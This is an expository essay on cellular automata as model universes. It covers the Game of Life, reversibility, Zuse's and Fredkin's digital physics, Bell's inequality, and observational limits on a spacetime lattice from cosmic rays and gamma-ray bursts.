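# Cellular automata as model universes for physics and for embedded agents

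## What a cellular automaton is and what a model universe must reproduce

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of finitely many states. All the cells change state at the same moment by the same rule, each according to the states of the cells near it. The mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann introduced the idea around 1950. Von Neumann wanted to know whether a machine could build a copy of itself, and he used a grid as a world simple enough to settle the question. Scientists have since used such grids to model traffic, chemical reactions, the growth of cities and warfare.

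Konrad Zuse, the German computer pioneer, Edward Fredkin of MIT, the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram and the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft have gone further and proposed, in quite different forms, that the physical world is a discrete computation of this kind or rests on one. Other writers use one famous automaton, Conway's Game of Life, as a small world with simple and fully known laws, without making any such claim about physics. They ask what an agent in that world would be, what the agent could control and how an observer could work out where it is.

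### The grid and its rule

Toffoli and Margolus (1990), in *Invertible Cellular Automata*, build the definition from a few parts. A lattice of cells, in one, two, three or more dimensions, plays the role of space. Each cell has a state from a finite list. The neighbourhood is a list of relative positions ("the cell itself, the cell to its left, the cell to its right"), and it is the same list everywhere. The table gives a new state for every possible combination of states in the neighbourhood. So if X is the neighbourhood and f the table, then

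new state of cell i = f(current states of the cells at positions i + X)

for every i at once. The states of all cells at one moment make up a configuration, and every configuration has exactly one successor. Toffoli and Margolus stress that this makes the model exact. A computer that solves a differential equation for a fluid gets an answer with a small error; a computer that runs an automaton gets the automaton's future with no error at all.

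The Game of Life, or just Life, is the best-known cellular automaton. The British mathematician John Conway devised it in 1970 as a simplification of von Neumann's much more complicated grid, and Martin Gardner published it that October in his *Scientific American* column. LifeWiki's *Conway's Game of Life* gives the rules. Life runs on an infinite grid of square cells, each live or dead, and a cell's neighbours are the eight cells that touch it along an edge or at a corner. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives. Every other cell is dead at the next tick. The game has no players, and once someone chooses the first configuration, the rule determines all the later ones.

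### A glider, tick by tick

The first pattern people follow in Life is usually the glider, which has five live cells. Below, `#` marks a live cell and the 4×4 window does not move.

```
tick 0     tick 1     tick 2     tick 3     tick 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
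```

At tick 0 the top cell and the bottom-left cell each have one live neighbour, so both die. The other three live cells have two or three live neighbours and survive. Two dead cells, one at the left end of the second row and one below the middle of the bottom row, have exactly three live neighbours and come alive. The dead cell in the middle has five, so it stays dead. Each later tick also brings two deaths and two births.

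The glider at tick 2 is its tick 0 pattern with rows and columns swapped, shifted one row down. Since Life's rule treats rows and columns alike, the next two ticks swap them back and add a shift of one column to the right. At tick 4 the original shape therefore reappears one cell down and one cell to the right. The cells themselves don't move, so a glider is an object in roughly the sense that a wave is. The last of the five original live cells to die, in the third row and third column, does so on the fourth tick, with four live neighbours.

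A random configuration in Life usually settles eventually into ash, which consists of stable and oscillating patterns, perhaps with a few gliders moving away. An eater is a stable pattern that destroys certain incoming patterns, including gliders, and then returns to its original shape.

The glider covers one diagonal step in four ticks. Nothing in Life can go faster than one step per tick, because a cell's next state depends only on the cells that touch it. If a single cell is changed, then ten ticks later the change can have affected only cells within a 21×21 square around it. In a cellular automaton whose neighbourhood reaches r cells out, the limit is r cells per tick. So every cellular automaton has a maximum speed of influence, which gives it something like the light cone of relativity (the region of space and time that an event can affect).

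### Computation universal rules

Some automata, including Life, are computation universal, meaning that they can imitate any computer given a suitable starting configuration. The proof for Life, as Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* describes it, finds patterns that serve as a computer's memory, wires with a clock, and logic gates. Gliders are the natural signals, with a glider for 1 and a gap for 0. The clock comes from a gun, a pattern that emits a new glider every 30 ticks. Conway had guessed that no finite pattern could grow for ever and offered $50 for a proof or disproof, and a team at MIT under Bill Gosper won the money with the gun in November 1970. Paul Rendell later built a complete Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, out of such parts.

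Turing proved that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Because Life is universal and can run any program, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary Life pattern will ever die out. For many patterns, the only way to find out what they will do is to run them.

### Reversible and irreversible rules

Every configuration has one successor. It may have any number of predecessors. Take these two Life configurations, on an otherwise empty grid:

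```
# #        # #
# .        # #
```

On the left, each live cell has two live neighbours and survives, and the empty corner has three and comes alive, giving the full 2×2 block. On the right, each live cell has three live neighbours, so all survive, nothing else changes, and the block stays as it is. Both patterns lead to the same block and the information about which came before is lost, so an observer who finds the block cannot recover it.

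A rule is reversible if every configuration has exactly one predecessor, so the present determines the past as well as the future. Life is irreversible. Edward Moore proved in 1962 that if two configurations differ only in a finite area and share a successor, then some configuration has no predecessor. The pair above meets this condition, so Life must have such configurations, which mathematicians call Garden of Eden configurations because they can occur only at the beginning.

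Reversible rules are very rare among all possible rules. Toffoli and Margolus recount that in 1971 Y. N. Patt searched 65,536 one-dimensional rules with two states and four neighbours and found eight reversible ones, all variants of a single uninteresting rule. Jarkko Kari later proved that no general procedure can tell whether a given two-dimensional rule is reversible. But reversible rules can be constructed without a search, because Fredkin found a method that turns any rule into a reversible one. Toffoli showed in 1976 that a rule can be both reversible and computation universal, which some had doubted.

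Reversibility in a cellular automaton is a slightly weaker property than the time-reversal symmetry of Newton's mechanics. If the planets' velocities were reversed, they would retrace their paths under the same laws. A reversible automaton can also be run backwards by a local rule, but that rule may differ from the forward one. Toffoli and Margolus construct an example in which influence spreads many times faster in one direction of time than in the other, and they know of nothing in physics that does the same.

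### Three claims that sound alike

Writers on this subject tend to shift between three claims. The first is that the universe is a cellular automaton, with a real grid on which electrons are patterns, as gliders are in the Game of Life. The second is that a cellular automaton can simulate physics. The third is that a cellular automaton is a useful toy world for thinking about something else.

The fact that cellular automata can simulate physics is weak evidence that the universe is one. The Game of Life can run any program, including a weather forecast, but nobody concludes from this that the weather is a Game of Life pattern. If the universe is a cellular automaton, it must be a universal one, since it contains computers. But even very simple rules can be universal, so this requirement does little to narrow down which rule the universe follows.

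How far cellular automata can simulate physics depends on what counts as simulation. In *Simulating Physics with Computers*, a 1981 lecture that he credited to Fredkin's influence, Richard Feynman (1982) wanted a machine, such as a cellular automaton, that would do exactly what nature does rather than approximate it numerically. For this to be possible, whatever happens in a finite region of space and time must take a finite number of logical operations. Current theory doesn't meet this condition because it includes infinitely small distances, so Feynman concluded that "if this proposition is right, physical law is wrong." This didn't trouble him, since measurements at the time left room for time to advance in jumps shorter than about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

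Feynman's other condition was that the number of computer elements should grow only in proportion to the volume of space and time being simulated. Quantum mechanics makes this hard for an ordinary computer, because describing R particles that can each be at any of N places takes N^R numbers, one for every arrangement. With as many particles as places, 10 places need 10¹⁰ numbers and 20 places need about 10²⁶. Ordinary probability has the same problem, but Feynman's solution there was to build the computer out of random elements and run it many times, so that each result occurs with the right frequency. For quantum systems he proposed a computer made of quantum parts, and Lloyd's *Universal Quantum Simulators* (1996) showed that such a computer can simulate any local quantum system. An ordinary automaton with unlimited cells and time can probably approximate anything in known physics, but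 nobody has shown that it can do so under Feynman's conditions.

A toy world has a different standard to meet. It may differ from physics in any respect that the argument doesn't use, but it can be hard to notice what an argument uses. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a machine in our world has to give off heat whenever it erases information. An agent in Life can destroy a stray glider with an eater without having to give off heat. Toffoli and Margolus complain that irreversible models of computing are a fairy world, where the second law of thermodynamics isn't enforced. A conclusion about what agents can do in Life might depend on their being able to erase information without giving off heat.

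### What a candidate universe has to get right

Anyone who claims that physics rests on a lattice owes an account of at least six features of the real thing.

Locality comes free. Physical influences do not outrun light, and an automaton's rule puts a ceiling on speed by definition.

Whether a cellular automaton is reversible depends on its rule. The known microscopic laws of physics lose no information, so a model universe should have a reversible rule, which excludes Life. A reversible rule also reproduces much of thermodynamics. On a finite grid, it maps configurations one to one, whereas Life maps many configurations to few as it settles into stable or repeating debris. Toffoli and Margolus argue that reversible automata obey the second law automatically.

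Conservation laws are harder to reproduce. In physics, Emmy Noether's theorem ties each conserved quantity to a continuous symmetry. Energy is conserved because the laws are the same at all times, and momentum because they are the same in all places. A lattice is the same only after a shift by a whole number of cells, so the theorem does not apply and the designer has to build conserved quantities into the rule. Life does not conserve even the number of live cells, which rose from three to four in the example above. According to Toffoli and Margolus, determining what an existing rule conserves is presumably about as hard as determining whether it is reversible.

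A square grid has preferred directions, unlike space. In Life, influence travels one cell per tick along a row or a diagonal, but a diagonal step is √2 times as long, so influence travels faster diagonally. Feynman called this the first difficulty of any lattice physics, because the speed of light would depend slightly on direction. He had no objection in principle to a small effect, but if someone named a size for it, he would cite an experiment on the lithium atom showing that the true effect was smaller.

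Sometimes the effect of the grid's directions disappears on its own at large scales. Suppose a walker takes random steps north, south, east and west on a street grid. After many steps, the chance of being x blocks east and y blocks north is proportional, in suitable units, to exp(−x²) · exp(−y²) = exp(−(x² + y²)). Since x² + y² is the squared distance from the start, the chance depends only on distance, not direction. Anything that spreads by diffusion behaves this way, but for waves and fluids the shape of the lattice still matters at large scales.

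The lack of a preferred frame is harder to recover. A frame is a state of uniform motion from which one measures, and Lorentz invariance, the symmetry of special relativity, requires the laws of physics and the speed of light to be the same in every frame. A maximum speed is only part of that requirement. A lattice has a preferred frame, because anything that stays on the same cell is at rest. A spinning top works the same on a smoothly moving train as it does at home, but the block in Life has no drifting version that the rule treats as the same block in another frame. A lattice theory of physics must therefore make its preferred frame undetectable at every scale anyone has tested.

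### Quantum correlations and Bell's inequality

A clever choice of rule alone cannot reproduce the remaining feature, which concerns experiments on pairs of particles that travel from a common source to two distant laboratories. In each run, the first laboratory makes one of two measurements, a or a′, the second makes b or b′, and each result is +1 or −1.

Suppose that each particle leaves the source with fixed answers to both questions it may meet. Write A and A′ for the first particle's answers and B and B′ for the second's, each of them +1 or −1, and let no answer depend on what the other laboratory chooses to measure. Now consider

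S = AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′).

If B and B′ are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is +2 or −2. If they are opposite, the first is 0 and the second is +2 or −2. Either way S is +2 or −2, so its average over many runs lies between −2 and 2. This bound is the CHSH inequality, which John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt derived in 1969 from the physicist John Bell's theorem of 1964.

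Quantum mechanics predicts a larger |S|. For two spin-one-half particles in the singlet state, the average product of the results is −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two laboratories' measurement directions. If a′, b, a and b′ lie in one plane at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, three of the four pairs are 45° apart and contribute −1/√2 each. The pair a′ and b′ is 135° apart, so its average is +1/√2, which is subtracted in S. The total is −2√2, so |S| is about 2.83. Boris Tsirelson proved in 1980 that no quantum state can give a larger |S|.

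Experiments agree with quantum mechanics. In 1998, Gregor Weihs and colleagues ran one of the cleanest tests that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem* (2004) reviews. They sent pairs of photons to stations 400 metres apart and switched the settings at random, completing each measurement within 100 nanoseconds, while light would have needed 1,300 to travel between the stations. They measured a CHSH value of 2.73 ± 0.02, above the limit of 2 for local hidden-variable theories. Their detectors missed many photons, which left a loophole. Experiments in 2015 closed both that loophole and the one left by possible signalling between the stations.

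The proof also works if each particle carries only probabilities instead of fixed answers, so that A, A′, B and B′ are averages between −1 and 1. The size of S is then at most |B + B′| + |B − B′|, which equals twice the larger of |B| and |B′| and so cannot exceed 2. A little randomness in the cells of an automaton therefore does not change this bound.

The proof's other main assumption is a strong form of locality. Given the full state of the pair at the source, neither the setting nor the result in one laboratory makes any difference to the probabilities in the other. This assumption rests on the idea that a correlation between distant events must come from a cause in their shared past. The proof also assumes that each measurement has a single outcome, which proponents of the many-worlds interpretation deny.

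The bound of 2 also requires statistical independence, the assumption that the choice of what to measure is uncorrelated with the hidden state of the particles. The assumption is needed because each laboratory makes only one measurement at a time, so no single run yields all four products in S. The experimenters compute four averages from four separate batches of runs, and the bound applies to S only if each batch is a fair sample of the same population of pairs.

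An ordinary automaton can reproduce the quantum correlations that violate Bell inequalities only by giving up one of the assumptions behind those inequalities. Its rule is local, so a result in one laboratory depends only on cells within reach of that laboratory, and it has a single history, so each measurement has one outcome. If the lattice's top speed is the speed of light and the cells are the whole of reality, the only assumption left to give up is statistical independence. Otherwise, the model could let the lattice carry influences much faster than light, or link distant cells, provided no experiment can detect this. It could also use quantum systems as cells, with a local, reversible quantum rule. Such a quantum cellular automaton can produce the correlations because its cells are quantum.

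In a deterministic grid, the experimenter, the device that picks the settings and the particles all arise from one initial configuration. It is therefore at least fair to ask why they should be statistically independent, though most physicists consider that assumption too innocent to doubt. According to *Counterfactual restrictions and Bell's theorem* (2019), people normally see only two ways for it to fail: retrocausality, where later events influence earlier ones, and superdeterminism, which 't Hooft chose.

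## Zuse's computing space

Konrad Zuse finished the Z3, a programmable computer built from telephone relays, in 1941. In his autobiography he recalled thinking about how one relay in a chain triggers the next, and supposing that a quantum of light must travel in the same way. He took about thirty years to put the idea into a form that satisfied him. In *Calculating Space*, Zuse (1969) asked whether nature is digital, analog or a mixture, and worked out by hand what particles might look like if it were digital. The German title, *Rechnender Raum*, is closer to "computing space". MIT had the book translated in 1970, and Fredkin, who had independently reached similar ideas, invited Zuse to visit.

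### Particles on a line

Zuse began with gas in a straight tube. Differences in pressure along the tube change the gas's velocity, and differences in velocity change its pressure. Simulations normally use steps so fine that their results hardly differ from those of the smooth equations. Zuse made the steps as coarse as he could and let pressure and velocity take only the values −1, 0 and 1.

The pressures p sit at evenly spaced points and the velocities v sit in the gaps between them. Every tick has two halves:

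new v = v − (p on its right − p on its left)

new p = p − (new v on its right − new v on its left)

Initially, p = 1 at one point, v = 1 in the gap to its left, and all other values are 0. The left gap has pressure 1 on its right and 0 on its left, so its velocity drops to 0. In the gap to the right of the point, the pressure difference is −1, so the velocity rises to 1. The point now has velocity 1 on its right and 0 on its left, so its pressure drops to 0, while the pressure at the next point to the right rises to 1. The pair has moved one point to the right, unchanged.

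Zuse called such a pattern a digital particle. This rule has four of them, and each has positive or negative pressure and moves left or right. All four move one point per tick, which is the highest speed the rule allows and the only one.

A pressure of 1 with no velocity beside it behaves much less like a gas. After one tick the pressures are 1, −1, 1, and after two they are 1, −1, 1, −1, 1. The total stays at 1, but the disturbance keeps spreading, and Zuse noted that its energy grows too. His rule conserves total pressure by construction, but nothing in it conserves energy.

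He then tried a softer medium, in which both differences are divided by 3 and rounded to the nearest whole number, with values of 2 now allowed. This rule has a slower particle:

```
          v   p   v   p   v
tick 0    1   2   1   .   .
tick 1    .   1   2   1   .
tick 2    .   .   2   2   .
tick 3    .   .   1   2   1
```

After three ticks the starting pattern reappears one point further right, so the particle moves at a third of the speed at which neighbouring cells can affect each other. Zuse suggested that the speed of light might likewise be far below the speed at which the cells of space switch. He asserted without proof that nobody inside such a world could send a signal at the faster speed.

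He also saw a likeness to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. The pressure sits on one point at some ticks and on two at others, so the particle's position is vague unless one knows which stage of its cycle it is in. The likeness is loose, because knowing the stage would remove all the uncertainty, and in quantum mechanics there is no such extra information to know.

### Collisions that look like chance

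Under the first rule, particles pass straight through each other. The rule only adds and subtracts, so two patterns on the same line evolve as if each were alone. Real particles react, so Zuse capped every sum and difference at 1 and −1, which makes 1 + 1 equal 1. Here are the pressures when two particles with positive pressure meet under the capped rule:

```
          odd distance     even distance
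tick 0    . . 1 1 . .      . 1 . 1 .
tick 1    . . 1 1 . .      . . 1 . .
tick 2    . 1 . . 1 .      . . 1 . .
tick 3    1 . . . . 1      . 1 . 1 .
```

On the left, the particles never land on the same point, so the cap never applies and they separate without delay. On the right, both pressures reach the same point at tick 1, where the cap reduces their sum from 2 to 1. The velocities cancel during the next tick, leaving a lone pressure with no velocity. Under the capped rule, this pressure splits into two particles that move apart, one tick later than they would have without the cap.

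The distance between two approaching particles shrinks by two points per tick, so it stays odd or even throughout the approach. An observer whose measurements were too coarse to resolve the grid could not tell beforehand which it was. After many collisions, he would report a delay with probability one half, although the system is deterministic.

Zuse (1994), in *Discrete Mathematics and Rechnender Raum*, compared the separation between classes of grid points to chess, where a bishop on white squares can never meet a bishop on black ones. He thought this separation might also explain quantum correlations between distant particles. If the source produces two particles on the same class of grid points, they stay in that class however far apart they travel. He concluded that this made the correlations easy to understand.

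That conclusion is wrong. The CHSH bound covers anything the particles bring with them from the source, including their position on the grid. Zuse insisted that his classes were not hidden parameters, since they concern only where a pattern sits on the grid. But the class is still part of the hidden state that the particles share, so the bound holds.

### Arrows and pockets in the plane

In two dimensions the shape of the grid begins to matter. Zuse first let every point with the value 1 pass it to its four neighbours. After t ticks such a pulse can have reached only the points with

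|x| + |y| ≤ t,

and these form a diamond. After 100 ticks the pulse is 100 steps away to the east. To the north-east it has got only as far as the point 50 steps east and 50 steps north, at a distance of √(50² + 50²) ≈ 71. It therefore travels 29% more slowly along the diagonals. In Life the diagonals are the fast directions. A larger neighbourhood gives a polygon with more corners, and no finite neighbourhood gives a circle.

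Zuse also tried setting each cell to the average of its four neighbours' values. This rule describes a random walk on a square grid, so the bulk of the pulse becomes round, as long as the values are kept exact. But the pulse also thins out as it spreads, and Zuse saw that he could not make particles from it.

Zuse used arrows to model particles. Each point can hold a horizontal arrow and a vertical one, and a lone arrow moves one point per tick in the direction it points. When a horizontal and a vertical arrow share a point, each moves one step and then they swap directions. Suppose two arrows start at (0, 0), one pointing right and the other up. After one tick, the first is at (1, 0) pointing up, and the second is at (0, 1) pointing right. After another tick, both are at (1, 1), again with one pointing right and the other up. Together they form a particle that moves diagonally, covering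 a distance of √2 every two ticks, or about 0.71 points per tick.

Arrows of different lengths let particles move in more directions. A particle made of a horizontal arrow of length 5 and a vertical one of length 2 moves five points across and two up in seven ticks, a speed of √29/7 ≈ 0.77. In general, a particle with arrows of lengths a and b takes a + b ticks to move a points across and b up, so every particle stays on the edge of the expanding diamond. Its direction fixes its speed, so no particle can overtake another heading the same way.

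A worse defect of the rule is that two particles can trap each other. If a particle moving up and right arrives at (0, 0) just as another moving down and left arrives at (1, 1), their four arrows circulate among the corners of that square forever, with a period of two ticks. Zuse called these patterns pockets. Nothing can destroy a pocket, but a pocket can destroy particles that run into it. Zuse wrote that all the particles would eventually end up as pockets, and he judged the model "of little use".

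When opposed arrows meet at the same point, they cancel and leave no trace, so the rule is irreversible. Zuse didn't regard this as a fault, because he doubted that the universe could be determined in both directions of time. Retracing the collisions in a gas of tiny balls, he reasoned, would take numbers with infinitely many decimal places. That difficulty comes from the balls' continuous positions. Fredkin later developed reversible rules that run backwards exactly with a handful of states per cell.

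### The preferred frame

Zuse listed the objections to a grid himself. A regular grid has preferred directions, and he knew of no experiment that had found any in nature, though he believed nobody had searched systematically. But around 1960, Vernon Hughes's group and Ronald Drever had separately looked for a directional effect in lithium nuclei and found none.

The clash with relativity worried Zuse more. In a universe made of cells, he wrote, it is "almost impossible to avoid the assumption of a superior system of movement". He hoped that it could stay hidden. A computer can approximate the equations of relativity to any accuracy, and perhaps space could too. But the approximation gets worse as a particle nears the speed of light, and Zuse guessed that at very high energies one would see what he called miscalculations.

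The effects of a grid should be easiest to see at high energies, because a particle's wavelength gets shorter as its energy rises. A wave that spans a million cells is barely affected by the grid, while one that spans four cells is a crude zigzag whose behavior depends on its direction.

Zuse was also uneasy about relativity because, for every moving observer, it allows another moving just as fast relative to the first, and so on without end, and he did not believe space could hold the unlimited detail this requires. He supposed that the spacing of the grid was considerably smaller than 10⁻¹³ centimetres, roughly the size of a proton, and left it to physicists to say whether they could detect it. In 1994 he conceded that the most powerful accelerators had shown no sign of a grid, and that the idea of a computing cosmos was still "far from having a solid foundation".

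### Cosmic rays and a cubic lattice

Physicists already calculate the strong nuclear force on a grid of points in space and time, a method called lattice QCD. Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, imagined the whole universe as a calculation of this kind, done on a cubic grid in the computationally cheapest way, and asked what its inhabitants would notice. If the spacing is b, a massless particle with momentum p has an energy E given by

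sinh²(bE/2) = sin²(bpₓ/2) + sin²(bp_y/2) + sin²(bp_z/2)

in units where the speed of light and Planck's constant are 1. When the wavelength is much longer than b, this reduces to E = p, as in relativity. The next term in the expansion gives

E² ≈ p² − (b²/12)(p⁴ + pₓ⁴ + p_y⁴ + p_z⁴).

High-energy light therefore travels slightly slower than low-energy light. The difference depends on direction, because the second bracket is 2p⁴ along a grid axis and (4/3)p⁴ along the diagonal of a cube.

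The formula also caps the energy of any particle at about 1/b, and Beane and colleagues got their best limit from that cap. Relativity predicts fewer cosmic rays above a certain energy, because faster protons collide with photons left over from the Big Bang and lose energy. Physicists have observed a drop. If the grid's energy cap causes this drop or lies above it, then 1/b is at least about 10¹¹ GeV, and b is at most about 10⁻²⁷ metres. This limit is rough. Beane and colleagues put the expected drop at 6 × 10²⁰ electronvolts, while the review *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) puts it at about 5 × 10¹⁹, which would weaken the limit on 1/b to about 5 × 10¹⁰ GeV.

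If the grid caused the drop, the arrival directions of the most energetic cosmic rays would show the symmetry of a cube. With a finer grid, collisions with the leftover photons would remove the protons before they had enough energy to reveal it. Most physicists expect that if space stops being smooth at all, it does so at the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, which is about sixty million times smaller than the limit.

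Beane and colleagues also derived weaker limits from the magnetism of the muon and from measurements of the strength of electromagnetism, but these limits disappear if the simulator uses a better method. They had to assume that protons, which are composite, obey the same formula as elementary particles. Cosmic rays still offer new tests. *Bounds on Lorentz invariance violation from muon fluctuations* (2026) uses variation in the number of muons between the particle showers that cosmic rays set off in the atmosphere.

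### Photons from gamma-ray bursts

If photons of different energies travel at slightly different speeds, a long enough journey will separate them. Gamma-ray bursts are flashes from distant galaxies and suit this test well. Suppose first that graininess slows a photon by a fraction E/E₁, where E₁ is an unknown energy scale, and that E₁ is the Planck energy, 1.22 × 10¹⁹ GeV. *Minimal-length kinematics of coherent light and a proposed two-color vacuum chronoscopy* (2026) gives the figures for the burst GRB 090510. Its most energetic photon had 31.2 GeV, and the effective travel time, allowing for the expansion of the universe, was 4.58 × 10¹⁷ seconds. The expected delay is

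4.58 × 10¹⁷ s × 31.2 / (1.22 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 1.17 s.

The photon arrived within 0.829 seconds of the low-energy flash, so E₁ must be at least 1.4 times the Planck energy. But nobody knows when the photon left the source. If it left before the flash, the delay could have been longer.

Cao, Aharonian and colleagues (2024) used far more photons in *Stringent Tests of Lorentz Invariance Violation from LHAASO Observations of GRB 221009A*. On 9 October 2022, LHAASO, an array of detectors at 4,410 metres in Daocheng, China, observed the brightest gamma-ray burst on record. Within 4,000 seconds it collected more than 64,000 photons with energies of 0.2 to 7 TeV (1 TeV is 1,000 GeV). Cao and colleagues sorted these into ten groups by energy and compared how the brightness of each group rose and fell. If E₁ were the Planck energy, a 1 TeV photon would have arrived about six seconds late.

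They expressed the delay as a number that would be 1 in that case, and their fit gave 0.066. They then shuffled the energies among photons that had arrived at nearly the same time, which removes any real delay. Fits to the shuffled data gave 0.063 on average, so almost all of the apparent delay came from the method. After subtracting this bias, they found that E₁ is above 1.0 × 10²⁰ GeV, about eight times the Planck energy. Piran and Ofengeim (2023), in *Lorentz Invariance Violation Limits from GRB 221009A*, independently found a limit of about six times the Planck energy from LHAASO's public data.

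This result does not rule out a grid near the Planck length, because the slowing on a cubic lattice has no term proportional to E. The first correction grows as E², and the limit on such effects is far weaker. If the slowing is governed by (E/E₂)², Cao and colleagues find that E₂ is above 6.9 × 10¹¹ GeV, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of the Planck energy. For the cubic lattice, E₂ is 2.4/b along an axis and 3/b along the diagonal of a cube, so 1/b must be at least 2.3 × 10¹¹ GeV whatever the direction. This is close to the cosmic-ray limit, which comes from entirely different data. If the spacing were the Planck length, a 1 TeV photon from this burst would arrive about 10⁻¹⁶ seconds late, far too short a delay to detect when the burst's brightness changes over seconds.

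Some other violations face much stricter limits. If a lattice slowed the two polarisations of light by different amounts, polarised light from distant sources would lose its polarisation on the way. *Constraints on birefringence-free photon theory within standard-model extension* (2026) notes that the limits on this effect are severe, and uses photons from bursts to test theories without it. *Constraints on Lorentz Invariance Violation from PeV Gamma Rays of Cygnus X-3* (2026) tests for photons that travel faster than ordinary light. Such photons would break up in flight, at a rate that rises as the nineteenth power of their energy for one such process, so the arrival of photons above 1,000 TeV from a star system in our galaxy is evidence against them. The cubic lattice makes photons slower, so this test hardly constrains it.

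Other recent work mostly refines the analysis of arrival times. Xi and Shu (2025), in *Constraints on Lorentz Invariance Violation from GRB 221009A Using the DisCan Method*, removed from LHAASO's data the delay that each candidate value of E₁ or E₂ would cause, and looked for the value that made the burst sharpest. Changing their measure of sharpness did not change the limits' order of magnitude. *Hierarchical Test of Lorentz Invariance with Gamma-Ray Burst Spectral-Lag Measurements* (2025) combines many bursts because each source emits its high-energy photons with its own lag.

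One possible hint of a violation also comes from GRB 221009A. Infrared and visible light between the galaxies should have absorbed nearly all of its most energetic photons, but slower photons would survive more easily. *Multi-TeV Gamma Rays from GRB 221009A* (2025) reports proposals based on this effect and finds that the value of E₁ they require is in tension with the limits from earlier bursts.

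*The 300 TeV photon from GRB 221009A* (2025) analyzes a photon that the Carpet array in the Caucasus recorded 4,310 seconds after the burst's afterglow began. If the photon came from the burst, it was probably at least 1,437 seconds late (99% confidence). LHAASO's limit on E₁ allows a delay of only about 215 seconds for a 300 TeV photon, but its limit on E₂ allows about six hours. A quadratic effect, which a cubic grid would produce, therefore remains possible. But this is a single photon, and it may have come from another source.

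### Violations that leak to low energies

These tests all assume that a grid has almost no effect at low energies. John Collins, Alejandro Perez, Daniel Sudarsky, Luis Urrutia and Héctor Vucetich argued in 2004 that this assumption is wrong for any ordinary quantum theory of interacting particles.

In such a theory a particle constantly interacts with brief fluctuations of the fields around it, which shift its properties, including its top speed. The total shift is the sum of the contributions from fluctuations of all wavelengths, down to the spacing of the grid. If the theory respects relativity at every scale, the shifts in top speed cancel. A grid spoils the cancellation because the shortest fluctuations are affected by the grid's preferred frame. Making the grid finer does not reduce the resulting shift, because the sum depends only on the ratio of wavelength to spacing. The remaining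 shift is about the square of the force's strength, or roughly one per cent for known forces.

Different particles feel different forces, so each kind would have its own top speed. The measured top speeds agree very closely. Beane and colleagues cite a limit of about one part in 10²³ on the difference between those of protons and photons. To meet that limit, the grid's designer would have to adjust its constants so that one-per-cent effects cancel to roughly twenty decimal places for every kind of particle. Collins and his co-authors argued that a discrete theory needs a mechanism that protects relativity, and that shrinking the grid to the Planck length does not provide one. They did not claim that adjusting the constants this precisely is impossible.

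Beane and colleagues reply that lattice QCD doesn't have this problem. Its grids treat time as a fourth direction of space, and the symmetry between the four directions forbids the terms that would give particles different top speeds. They admit in a footnote that versions with ordinary time are different. That exception matters for Zuse because a cellular automaton has ordinary time, with each state producing the next. Lattice QCD has no such step and instead computes averages over whole four-dimensional arrangements. An automaton that describes our world has to behave like interacting quantum fields at low energies. Its defender would therefore still have to explain why all the top speeds agree, even though the calculation by Collins and his co-authors is about quantum fields and not automata.

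### Random points instead of a grid

Space and time can be discrete without forming a regular lattice. Some lattices lose their preferred directions at large scales, but they still have a preferred reference frame. Wolfram hopes to recover relativity from networks that update in no fixed order. Causal set theory avoids a preferred frame by scattering the points of spacetime at random.

In one dimension of space, with light travelling at speed 1, events can be described by u = t + x and v = t − x. For a moving observer, every u is multiplied by some number k and every v is divided by it. For k = 2, a grid of 1 × 1 squares in u and v becomes a grid of 2 × ½ rectangles, so the two observers see different grids. If points are instead scattered at random with an average of one per unit of area, the second observer also sees a random scatter with the same average density, because the change of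 observer preserves area.

Luca Bombelli, Joe Henson and Rafael Sorkin proved a stronger result in *Discreteness without Symmetry Breaking* (2006), which applies to each particular scatter of points as well as to the scattering process. In an ordinary plane, a particular scatter does favour a direction, such as the direction from a given point to its nearest neighbour, even if the process favours none. They showed that in the space-time of special relativity no rule of this kind can extract a preferred frame from the points.

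The reason for this also has a drawback. In relativity, the separation between an event and a later one that it can influence depends on the product uv, where u and v are coordinates along the two directions in which light can travel. The events with a separation below 1 fill the region 0 < uv < 1, whose area is the integral of 1/u from zero to infinity, which is infinite. However small a separation we choose, infinitely many points lie within it, nearly all of them far away in space and time along the paths of light rays, so no point has a nearest neighbour.

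A random scatter of points that respects relativity therefore has no finite neighbourhoods for a cellular automaton's rule to use. Physicists can still write equations on such a scatter. Sorkin built a version of the wave equation that adds contributions from successive layers of a point's past with alternating signs, so that the distant ones cancel on average. The random fluctuations around that average grow as the points get denser. To limit them, he had to spread the equation over a length much greater than the typical spacing of the points, and it isn't local below that length.

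## Fredkin's reversible automata

Fredkin wanted a physics that never loses information, whereas Zuse had accepted rules that do. Fredkin's premise in *Finite Nature* (1992) was also more general than Zuse's. He assumed that space and time are discrete at some scale and that every finite volume of space-time has only finitely many possible states. He called the physics he hoped to build on this premise Digital Mechanics. Its cells might be as large as 10⁻¹³ centimetres or as small as the Planck length. If they were close to the Planck length, an electron would be a structure spread over more than 10⁶⁰ bits.

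Fredkin's evidence was historical. Matter, electric charge, light and angular momentum all turned out to come in units, and no such question has ever been settled in favour of continuity. But he also remarked that it is hard to imagine a proof that some quantity has no finite description, however fine. If no such proof is possible, no experiment could settle a question in favour of continuity, and the historical record would favour discreteness even if some quantities were continuous.

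### From finitely many states to a grid of cells

Fredkin first wrote that the theory of automata applies if the next state of every small region depends only on its neighbours in space and time. A page later he drops this condition and takes Finite Nature alone to mean that some cellular automaton underlies physics.

Finiteness does not imply locality. A computer's memory has finitely many states, but a program can copy a value from any address to any other in one operation. Finiteness also does not imply a regular grid, or one rule for every place and time.

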